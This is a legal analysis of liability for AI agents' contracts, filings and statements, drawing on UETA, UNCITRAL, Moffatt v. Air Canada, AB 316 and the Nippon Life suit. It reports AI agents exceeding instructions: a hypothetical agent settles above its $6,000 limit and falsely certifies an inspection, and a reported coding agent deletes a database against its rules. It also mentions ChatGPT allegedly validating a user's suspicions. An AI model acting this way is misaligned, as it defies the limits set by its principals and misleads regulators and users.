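Section 10 of UETA lets people avoid the effect of some errors in electronic transactions. Under paragraph (1), if the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, a party who followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other party missed by not following it. Paragraph (2) lets an individual avoid the effect of their own error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly tell the other side and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and must not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot contract out of paragraph (2). Under paragraph (3), other law, including the law of mistake, governs all other errors.

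The ordinary case under paragraph (2) is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation screen. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, apply the paragraph much more widely, using the hypothetical of an AI shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs when the customer wanted one. In their view, the customer can reverse the purchase if the assistant offered no way to prevent or correct the error, regardless of its provider's disclaimers. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also reads the rule as letting people reverse deals their AI agents made without giving them a chance to prevent or correct errors.

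The trouble with this reading is that the customer's assistant made the error, not the customer. Section 9 offers the best way around this. If the assistant's click is the customer's act, then perhaps the assistant's error is also the customer's, made in dealing with the shop's checkout system, which is another person's electronic agent. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in Amazon v. Perplexity when it held that the shopper was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

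The drafters' comments support a narrower reading. They limit paragraph (2) to human error and leave an electronic agent's own error to paragraph (1) or the law of mistake. A defender of the wider reading could reply that the drafters had the shop's program in mind, but they also discuss a buyer whose own system turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000. They call this a "change" and give the buyer's own typing slip as an example of an "error". Paragraph (2) covers errors but does not mention changes.

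The narrow reading also fits the rule's purpose better. A business that takes orders through a program has a reason to add a confirmation screen, because doing so can defeat the customer's right to cancel. When the customer is an AI agent, the shop can show the screen but cannot tell whether a human has looked at it. Under the wide reading, the shop would bear the cost when somebody else's product lacks a safeguard. Stern and Greenwood themselves ask whether any purchase by such an assistant would be final before its user had reviewed it, and they describe the rules as largely untested.

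On the narrow reading, the rule still protects a customer who types the wrong quantity into a shop's own AI assistant. The case is harder when a customer mistypes an instruction to an AI agent run by a separate company, and the agent orders 100 mugs as instructed. A human made the error and the agent arguably belongs to another person, which favors protecting the customer. But section 10 concerns records that pass between the parties to a transaction, and the company that runs the agent is not the seller.

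For small purchases, card rules may matter more than contract law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that when a cardholder disputes a payment, the merchant may have to bear the loss unless it can prove that the cardholder authorised it. This is difficult to prove when an AI agent paid. A user with a weak argument under contract law may therefore still get the money back, and few merchants would sue over a small purchase. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises payment providers and merchants to record exactly what the user authorised, including limits on amounts, and to ask for approval of riskier payments.

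### The repair firm's $9,000 settlement

In the repair-firm example, the AI agent settled the customer's lawsuit by email for $9,000, although the owner had told it not to go above $6,000. Suppose the customer wrote their own emails and did not know about the limit. Section 10(2) does not help the owner on the narrow reading, because no electronic agent was acting for the customer. On the wide reading, the owner could try to cancel the settlement, because the AI agent never gave the owner a chance to check the figure. Even then, the owner would probably lose that right once the customer dropped the lawsuit, because the owner would have received the benefit of the deal.

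Four other rules could decide who bears the extra $3,000. If one of them releases the owner, there is no settlement, not even for $6,000, and the lawsuit continues.

| Rule | Who probably bears the extra $3,000 | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution under UETA | The owner | A hacker sent the email; the email made the deal subject to the owner's approval; the customer skipped an agreed confirmation call |
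| Apparent authority | The owner | The owner had told the customer that only they could approve a settlement |
| Ratification | The owner, if they learn the figure and accept the deal anyway | The owner objects as soon as they find out |
| Mistake | The owner | The customer knew, or had reason to know, that the figure was a mistake |

The customer's simplest argument is that UETA attributes the program's acceptance to the owner who put it to work, even if the program exceeded a limit the customer never saw. The owner can reasonably reply that the drafters' examples don't cover a program that breaks its instructions. One involves a computer placing an automatic order within the limits its user had programmed, and the other involves an employee with authority to sign. But the drafters also wrote in their introduction that the actions of machines bind the people who use them, without mentioning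 whether the machines must follow instructions. A court would probably side with the customer, who could not check what the owner had told the AI agent.

If a court treated the AI agent as a legal agent instead, the customer would need to show that it had apparent authority. The owner probably created that authority by letting the AI agent conduct the whole negotiation. An email from the owner saying "my assistant will handle this" would strengthen the customer's case, but an email from the AI agent saying it had full power to settle would not.

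Even if the AI agent had no authority, the owner's later conduct could still bind them to the deal. If the owner found the email on Friday, said nothing, and let the customer drop the lawsuit on Monday, a court could easily treat that as ratification. The owner also cannot pay $6,000 and keep the benefit of the dismissal, because ratification covers the whole deal.

The law of mistake is the owner's last resort. As Stern and Greenwood summarise the American rule, someone who alone was mistaken can escape a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the deal, had a material effect that hurt them, and was not a risk they bore. The other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (extremely unjust). Paying 50% more than the limit is probably material. But a court could well decide that someone who tells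 a program to "sort out" their affairs and stops watching it bears the risk. It could also decide that the owner wrongly predicted how the AI agent would behave, which is not a legal mistake because that requires a wrong belief about an existing fact.

The owner could still have a defense based on what the customer knew. If the customer's last demand had been for $5,500, an acceptance at $9,000 would look like an obvious error. If the AI agent had written "I can go up to $6,000" earlier in the exchange, the customer could hardly claim to have believed that the agent had authority to pay more, and the owner would have a good argument under both apparent authority and mistake. Less extreme errors are harder to call obvious. Desai and Riedl imagine sales software that sells a product at half its value, but a buyer might think the product was on sale.

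The owner could also try to recover the $3,000 from the company that supplied the AI agent, but the terms of service would probably prevent this.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs make the contract?

A test based on what the other party knew is harder to apply when that party was also using a program. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. It has no force until a state enacts it, with or without changes. The text, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, expressly covers non-deterministic systems, whose output can vary even when the input is the same. It therefore fits AI agents better than UETA does.

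Article 7 of the Model Law attributes a system's action as the parties have agreed or, if they have no agreement, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Nobody can deny attribution solely because the result was unexpected. This rule fills the gap in UETA that the repair firm's owner would try to exploit. According to the guide, the aim is to identify the person behind the output, since the system is a tool with no will of its own. The Model Law does not cover claims the user may have against the company providing the system.

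Article 8 limits this rule. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it. A footnote lets states choose whether to enact such provisions.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, using a program designed by one of B2C2's directors. He had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the program could not find enough market prices. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. The exchange's software then closed out the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them from B2C2 at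 about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that the trades were therefore void. It had to show that B2C2 had known of the mistake, although only programs had been involved at the time. The majority held that what mattered was what the programmer who designed B2C2's program had known, from when he wrote it until the trades took place. The program was deterministic, so it did exactly what he had written. He had not believed that only a mistaken buyer would pay the price he chose, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have allowed them to be reversed.

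The majority's test in Quoine fits AI agents badly because nobody sets their prices in advance. The developer's programmers know nothing about the particular deal, and the user may have typed one line of instructions. A court looking for a human who foresaw the mistake will usually find none, so the party that gained from it will keep the gain. Article 8 is closer to Lord Mance's approach because it includes what a party *should* have known. It might not have changed the result in Quoine, however, because the exchange's terms described filled orders as irreversible, and article 8 allows parties to agree on a different rule.

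Suppose the customer in the repair-firm example had also used an AI agent, which read the line "I can go up to $6,000" and then accepted $9,000. If the customer never opened the email, no human on that side knew of the limit. Under article 8, a court could still decide that the customer could reasonably be expected to have known, since the email was in their inbox. This seems fairer, because otherwise people would be better off not reading what their AI agents receive.

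However, Article 8 also requires the owner to show that they could not reasonably have expected the AI agent to exceed its limit. The more often people hear of AI agents ignoring instructions, the harder this is to show.

Lawmakers are working on the subject outside the United States. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a model law meant to help countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted UETA in the United States, announced seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), but none concerns electronic contracts. American courts will probably have to work with UETA's 1999 text for some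 time.

### Terms that only the AI agent saw

No court appears to have decided whether a user agrees to terms that only an AI agent saw. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply agency principles to autonomous AI systems, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide in August 2026 whether an order placed by Perplexity's Assistant binds the shopper. The closest decisions concern people who clicked for themselves. Many of these decisions involve arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and often rule out group lawsuits.

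Judges in these cases ask whether the page gave reasonable notice of the terms and whether the person then did something that showed agreement. Proskauer compares three rulings from 2026:

- In Tejon v. Zeus Networks, the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the link to the terms was in small grey text beneath large red buttons.
- In Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, the Sixth Circuit enforced one because the notice was close to the button, the link was in a contrasting blue, and a user looking for a mortgage would expect terms.
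- In Hoover v. Cleo AI, a Pennsylvania federal court reached different results for different users. Those who had only clicked "Continue" were not bound, because nothing told them that this meant agreement. Those who later clicked "I agree" below a full statement of the terms were bound.

These rulings depend on what a reasonable person would notice, which makes them awkward to apply to software. An AI agent that reads the text underlying a page can find small grey print as easily as a headline. One that works from screenshots might miss it, and either kind might never open the link. The user may never see the page, in which case even a perfectly designed one gives them no notice. A court could judge the page as if a human had been looking at it. This would be simple and would let merchants rely on their existing designs, but it would bind users to terms they had no chance to see. The court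 could instead treat what the AI agent read as the user's knowledge, but this would require a detailed record of the visit.

Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, expects users to have a stronger argument that terms are unconscionable when an AI agent accepts the terms for them. Courts usually reject this argument because the user could have read the terms before clicking, but that reason is weaker if the user was never on the page. The merchant can reply that the user chose to stay away, and that the terms are no harsher because a program accepted them. This reply is convincing for the price and ordinary delivery terms, which anyone who sends an AI agent shopping should expect. It is less convincing for unexpected terms, such as those in one of Patel's examples, where a household AI agent buys a replacement product and the terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription.

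Timing is another difficulty, because the user may instruct the AI agent weeks before it picks a seller, and the terms may change in between. Patel advises companies to save the exact terms in force at purchase and to decide in advance which event counts as agreement. Goodwin suggests that merchants try to show their terms to the user before the AI agent completes the deal. That would settle many of these disputes but make using an AI agent less convenient.

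A user can tell an AI agent never to accept an arbitration clause, but the merchant cannot see that instruction, just as the customer could not see the $6,000 limit. If the agent accepts the clause anyway, the user will probably have to challenge how the page presented it rather than rely on the instruction.

### Proving what the programs agreed

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and David Hoffman, a contract law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that such disputes will be common and expensive. According to the AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, their 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, predicts that courts will resolve them with doctrines developed for human buyers, with unpredictable results. They do not expect the market to fix the problem by itself, and want the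 companies building these systems to create the missing legal infrastructure.

Their main example, which McCormack describes in the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, is a manufacturer whose AI agent handles routine supplier contracts. The agent is misconfigured, and in 12,000 transactions over one weekend it accepts a clause requiring the manufacturer to cover suppliers against claims by outsiders, including claims caused by the suppliers' own conduct. On Monday, the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. McCormack says that by the time anyone notices, the manufacturer has ratified most of the deals, although no human has read the terms.

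That last step is open to doubt, because ratification normally requires knowledge of the relevant facts, and nobody at the manufacturer knew about the clause. But a court could hold that a firm that pays invoices without reading the terms takes the risk of what they contain. The suppliers may not need to prove ratification. If the AI agent is a tool, its acceptance over the weekend already bound the manufacturer, which would then have to argue mistake or challenge the clause itself.

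The example is more persuasive about scale, because a program can repeat an error thousands of times in two days, while a human buyer who misread a clause would repeat it a few times before someone noticed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which summarises an interview with McCormack and Hoffman, mentions possible class actions over errors that AI agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions, and the difficulty of proving what an agent agreed to.

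McCormack's organisation has proposed a partial remedy for the problem of proof. More than twenty protocols for commerce between AI agents existed by March 2026, and none of them covered legal terms or disputes, according to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* (2026). In June, the AAA and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol, with Google and IBM among the first contributors. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how it works:

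1. The seller publishes its terms where an AI agent can find them.
2. Before committing, the AI agent fetches the terms and checks them against a fingerprint, a short code computed from the exact text.
3. The payment system records the fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. If a dispute arises, either side recomputes the fingerprint from its copy. If anyone has altered a word, the codes will not match.

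This would be good evidence of which document applied, and neither side would have to trust the other's files. But the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* only requires a seller to publish one small file at a fixed place on its website, with a single required entry that links to the terms. The fingerprint is optional, so a seller can comply and still have no proof of what its terms were on the day of a sale.

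The protocol may also help sellers more than users. A record that an AI agent fetched the exact terms before paying can help a seller enforce an arbitration clause, but it does not show that a human read the terms. The AAA has an interest in the subject because it earns money from resolving disputes. McCormack argues, however, that a non-profit with no stake in the volume of sales is the right body to bring the industry together.

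McCormack acknowledges that the protocol does not solve hallucinations or settle whether an AI agent had authority, and the AAA says that it makes an agreement provable, not enforceable. The protocol would do little for the repair firm, because the emails already show that the AI agent accepted $9,000, and there was no payment with the acceptance that could carry a fingerprint. The customer needed to know about the $6,000 limit, but the owner had told only the AI agent.

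## Who answers for what an AI agent tells a regulator, a government office or a customer?

A false statement to a public office is usually a crime only if a person knew it was false, whereas a contract can bind someone who did nothing wrong. Offices receive far more forms than they can check, so they require a person to certify each one and can punish that person for lying. When an AI agent fills in the form, the person who certifies it may know nothing about its contents. US rules on patents and trademarks, tax returns and company accounts all depend on personal certification, but they differ in how they treat a signer who did not know what they were certifying.

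### Patent and trademark filings

At the US Patent and Trademark Office, the person whose name is on a paper must enter the signature personally, usually by typing it between two forward slashes. Neither an assistant nor a program may type it for them. Under the office's April 2024 guidance on AI tools, a patent lawyer can sponsor an online account for an assistant but not for an AI system, because only a natural person may hold one.

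Anyone who presents a paper to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, lawyer or not, certifies under 37 CFR 11.18 that what they state from their own knowledge is true and that they believe the rest. They also certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry, much as they would under Rule 11 in court. The office's 2024 guidance says that simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry. If an AI agent writes that a company is already selling goods under a trademark, the signer has to find out whether it is.

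The patent office can impose its own penalties for carelessness. It can strike the paper, give it less weight, end the proceedings or refer a lawyer for discipline. A prosecution under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general federal law against false statements, requires that the person acted "knowingly and willfully". Under the Therasense decision of 2011, a court will refuse to enforce a patent because its owner misled the office only if the owner had a specific intent to deceive.

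The law is less settled for trademarks. In 2021 the office's trial board considered the case of a lawyer who had signed a declaration without reading it carefully. The declaration falsely stated that no legal proceedings over the trademark were pending. The board held that reckless disregard for the truth amounted to fraud, and it cancelled the registration. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2023 because the statute did not allow cancellation for a false declaration of that kind. The court did not decide whether recklessness amounts to fraud. Someone who signs a declaration completed by an AI agent without reading it is in much the same position as that lawyer.

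If the AI agent also types the signature, the paper has no valid signature, and the user could lose the application. In 2021 the office ended proceedings on thousands of trademark applications from Shenzhen Huanyee, a Chinese filing agency, after finding that it had entered other people's signatures, among other violations. The user would still be responsible for what the application said, and could have to explain it, because the certification, like the one in Rule 11, also covers people who file or submit a paper without signing it.

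### Tax returns

People who file a US federal income tax return declare under penalty of perjury that they have examined it and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. A taxpayer who lets an AI agent complete and submit a return unread has made a false declaration about examining it, even if every figure is right. Prosecution for that alone is unlikely, because the crime covers false statements about material matters such as income.

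The penalties depend on the taxpayer's state of mind:

| State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Wilfully signing a return they do not believe is true | A crime, with up to three years in prison |
| Intending to evade tax | A civil fraud penalty of 75% of the tax underpaid through fraud |
| Carelessness | A penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax |
| Reasonable cause and good faith | The tax and interest, but usually no 20% penalty |

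In Cheek v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of tax law can defeat a charge of wilfulness, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. A taxpayer who honestly believed an AI agent's figures has therefore not committed a crime that requires wilfulness.

The 20% penalty is the more realistic risk, and taxpayers have often tried to avoid it by blaming software. The Tax Court reasoned in Bunney v. Commissioner (2000) that tax software is only as good as the information its user enters, and it rejected a similar excuse in Lam v. Commissioner (2010). But in Olsen v. Commissioner (2011) it excused a man who made a single data-entry mistake in a tax program, because he had tried in good faith to file correctly and had used the program's error checks. The court judged how carefully he had used the software, so a taxpayer who relies on an AI agent has a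 fair argument if they check the return against the underlying documents, but almost none if they never open it.

A taxpayer who relied on a human adviser has a better excuse than one who relied on an AI agent. Courts generally ask whether the adviser was a competent professional, and whether the taxpayer supplied accurate information and relied on the advice in good faith. An AI agent has no professional qualification, so it would probably fail the first condition even if its answers were as good as an accountant's. That seems hard on people who can't afford an accountant, and the case for changing the test will grow as the tools improve.

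The Supreme Court held in United States v. Boyle (1985) that a taxpayer can't delegate the duty to file on time, so relying on even a good adviser doesn't excuse a late return. In 2023 a federal appeals court applied that rule to a man whose accountant had failed to get his electronic returns filed for three years. The same rule would probably apply to a user whose AI agent reports that it has filed a return when the tax authority's system has rejected it.

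An electronic return also needs the taxpayer's signature, usually a personal identification number. By statute, a name signed on a return is evidence that the person signed it, so a taxpayer whose AI agent entered the number would have to prove otherwise. Proving it could leave the taxpayer worse off, because an unsigned return generally doesn't count as a return. Late-filing penalties may then build up, and the usual time limit for the government to claim more tax never begins.

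### Company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. Each officer attests that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for internal controls (the procedures that keep the accounts accurate), have evaluated those controls, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. No one else can sign for them, even under a power of attorney.

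The words "based on their knowledge" protect an officer who didn't know that a figure was false, but they don't qualify the statements about reviewing the report and evaluating the controls. An officer who signs after reading an AI agent's summary instead of the report may be truthful about the figures but make a false statement about the review. If an AI agent also prepares the accounts, its access and the checks on its work become part of the controls that the officer has to evaluate.

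Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own. Section 906 of the act requires a separate certification, and an officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the violation was wilful. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for this crime. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but Scrushy argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009 a state judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a shareholder lawsuit.

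An executive could make the same argument about an AI agent, and there would be no subordinate to testify against it, although the software's logs might provide evidence against it. The argument helps less in civil enforcement. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could sue officers for certifying false accounts. It also held that when a company corrects its accounts because of misconduct, the commission could recover the officers' bonuses even if the misconduct was not their own.

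### The repair firm's inspection statement

The repair firm's AI agent renewed the firm's trade licence by falsely stating that a safety inspection had taken place. A state or city usually issues such a licence, so state or local law would apply, but many false-statement crimes, like the federal one, require a person who knew the statement was false. In this case, the AI agent is not a person, and the owner never saw the form.

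Prosecutors can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case whose test courts also use in criminal cases, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

| What the owner knew | Is it a crime? | Evidence that would matter |
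|---|---|---|
| They told the AI agent to report an inspection that never happened | Yes, because the owner used the AI agent to make the statement | The owner's instructions |
| They knew there had been no inspection, expected the AI agent to claim one, and avoided looking | Possibly, as deliberate ignorance | Messages about the form, or a warning they dismissed |
| They told it to "sort out" the paperwork and never thought about the form | Probably not | The lack of any such messages |
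| They found out later and repeated the claim to the office | Yes, for the repeated claim | Anything the owner wrote after finding out |

The owner in the example is in the third row. Careless delegation probably leaves nobody criminally responsible for the statement, although the office received a lie. The AI agent might even have read an email in the owner's inbox cancelling the inspection. In a civil case, the law can often treat an employer as knowing what an employee knows, but if the AI agent is a tool, it has no knowledge to attribute to the owner.

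Ayres and Balkin's presumption that software intends the foreseeable results of its actions would close this gap, but it would also convict a repairer who was only careless. A better solution may be to punish carelessness with smaller penalties, as the tax system does. Under the False Claims Act, which allows civil penalties for false claims on federal money, a person acts "knowingly" if they recklessly disregard the truth. If the firm repaired equipment for a federal agency and its AI agent billed for inspections that never took place, the owner's failure to check would be a weak defence.

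The licensing office could still withdraw the licence and an injured customer could still sue, usually without having to prove a deliberate lie. The owner should correct the statement as soon as they find it, because from then on they can't plead ignorance.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

If the AI agent had told a customer about the imaginary inspection, the customer would not need to prove that anyone knew the statement was false. Carelessness can be enough, as it was in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about a business and its chatbot, decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia.

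After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay, and Moffatt sued without a lawyer.

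Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers just as it was for an ordinary page.

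The phrase "separate legal entity" is now famous as the airline's defence, but it is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. Taken literally, that argument would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff said, so Rivers never had to consider a developed case for treating software as a legal person.

Rivers did not hold that a business must pay for every error its chatbot makes. He applied the tort of negligent misrepresentation, under which Moffatt had to show that:

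- Air Canada owed a duty of care
- the statement was untrue or misleading
- Air Canada had made it carelessly
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- the reliance had caused a loss.

Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used or produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that documented its testing and placed a clear warning beside the chat might do better, though Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

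The decision is a small-claims ruling and binds no court. Within days, the legal academic Steve Hedley described it as "low-level" and the problem as "only rather superficially analyzed" in an email to other specialists titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024). The criticism is fair. The chatbot only answered a question, so the ruling does not show what would have happened if an AI agent had issued the refund itself. Still, any business would struggle to explain why its customers should bear the cost of its software's mistakes.

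### The US and British regulators

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (quoted in Brinsa, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, 2026). When a tool does what someone told it to do, he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said "audit trails tell the real story", according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applied the message to every business that uses AI agents.

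Ferguson was mainly talking about AI developers. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Days later, the FTC opened an investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs.

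His comparison works best when the tool did as it was told. Brinsa gives a counterexample. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. The deletion took about nine seconds and broke the company's written safety rules for the agent. But the agent never went beyond the access it had been given, and people controlled that access. The repair firm's $6,000 limit, like those safety rules, was only an instruction.

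As Brinsa points out, no rule, statute or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks yet. Zweifel-Keegan therefore goes too far when he thinks the chair's emphasis on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard" for companies to keep detailed logs. Legal support may not come soon. In January an FTC official said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

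The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and does not require proof that a company meant to deceive. But a policy statement the commission proposed in 2026 would not treat a wrong AI output as a violation in itself. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a company could still deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely errors are, or by designing a system to put other goals ahead of accuracy when consumers reasonably expect it to aim for the truth.

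Ferguson was also cautious in earlier decisions. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a provider is responsible for a customer's deception only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. Under his leadership, the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. On the day of his dissent, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. A business that speaks to customers through an AI agent is closer to DoNotPay than to Rytr, because the agent's statements are the business's own.

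Britain's Competition and Markets Authority states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

The CMA also advises businesses to:

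- tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions
- test the AI agent before using it
- have someone with suitable experience review its exchanges regularly
- fix problems quickly, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

One example in the guidance is an AI agent that handles refunds and ignores the company's extended returns policy. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is. If an agent gives a customer a wrong answer about a refund, the business is responsible whether the agent is compared to a tool or an employee. The two comparisons give different results when the business itself has been careful, as with the repair firm's false accusation of fraud.

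### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has put a similar principle into statute. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

Lawmakers were acting early, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defence and cited Moffatt as an attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, though they did not defend the argument itself. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to the Office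 of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025).

The final text still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, including carelessness in a negligence case. A plaintiff in Moffatt's position who sued for negligence in California would therefore have to show that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

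Foreseeability will probably cause the most argument. A defendant can't plead that the AI acted on its own, but it can offer evidence that nobody could have predicted what the AI did, and in practice the two arguments may be nearly the same. A court could separate them by asking what the defendant should have anticipated. Few people could predict the exact words of a hallucination, but anyone who puts an AI agent to work should expect some false statements. If courts held defendants liable only when the particular error was foreseeable, defendants could in effect still plead that the AI acted on its own.

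Fault can be divided only among people and entities, and a court is unlikely to count an AI system as an "entity" because that would defeat the purpose of the law. The division can matter a lot for a user with little money. In California, a defendant found partly at fault may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

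If a faulty machine injured the repair firm's customer, AB 316 would bar the firm's owner from arguing that the AI agent made the false inspection statement on its own. The owner could still argue that an inspection would not have found the fault, or that the supplier had designed the agent to fill in blank answers with guesses. AB 316 would not affect a prosecution, because it bars a defence against a plaintiff's claim of harm and does not change what a prosecutor must prove about the owner's knowledge.

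The state's analyses differ on how much the law changes. The judiciary committee presented the law as preserving the existing rule that people are responsible for harm they cause. The floor analysis included another committee's warning that removing a defence might encourage more lawsuits and raise costs for courts and public agencies. If no defendant ever won with the defence, the effect is likely to be small.

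### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by telling some deployers in advance how to supervise their systems. These duties apply to "high-risk" AI and include:

- following the provider's instructions
- assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitoring the system and reporting serious incidents
- keeping its automatic logs for at least six months
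- telling people when the system helps to make certain decisions about them.

Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the likely effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

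Even then, the duties would probably not cover the repair firm's AI agent. The high-risk list includes systems that help public authorities decide who receives benefits, but not systems that fill in a licence form for an applicant. The office's software could therefore face stricter rules than the agent that supplied the false answer.

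## Can the company that built the AI be made to share the responsibility?

Users are responsible for most of what their AI agents file, sign or state, and developers have so far paid for very little of it. Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in a Chicago federal court on 4 March 2026, is among the first to test whether that will last. Nippon has no contract with OpenAI, but wants the company to compensate it for papers that ChatGPT helped someone else file.

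### The Nippon Life complaint

Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover from Nippon Life through her employer, Nippon Express USA. Nippon Life (2026) states in its complaint that it approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, then stopped paying in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She sued, and they settled on 2 January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she gave up every claim connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice.

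On 3 January 2025 she told her lawyer that the settlement might have left out important facts and that she wanted to challenge it. Her lawyer turned her down four days later. ChatGPT then allegedly agreed that the lawyer was manipulating her, and she used it to draft a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court reopen a finished case for reasons such as fraud or newly discovered evidence. In the motion, she accused her lawyers of pressing her to sign a blank signature page. The judge rejected the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

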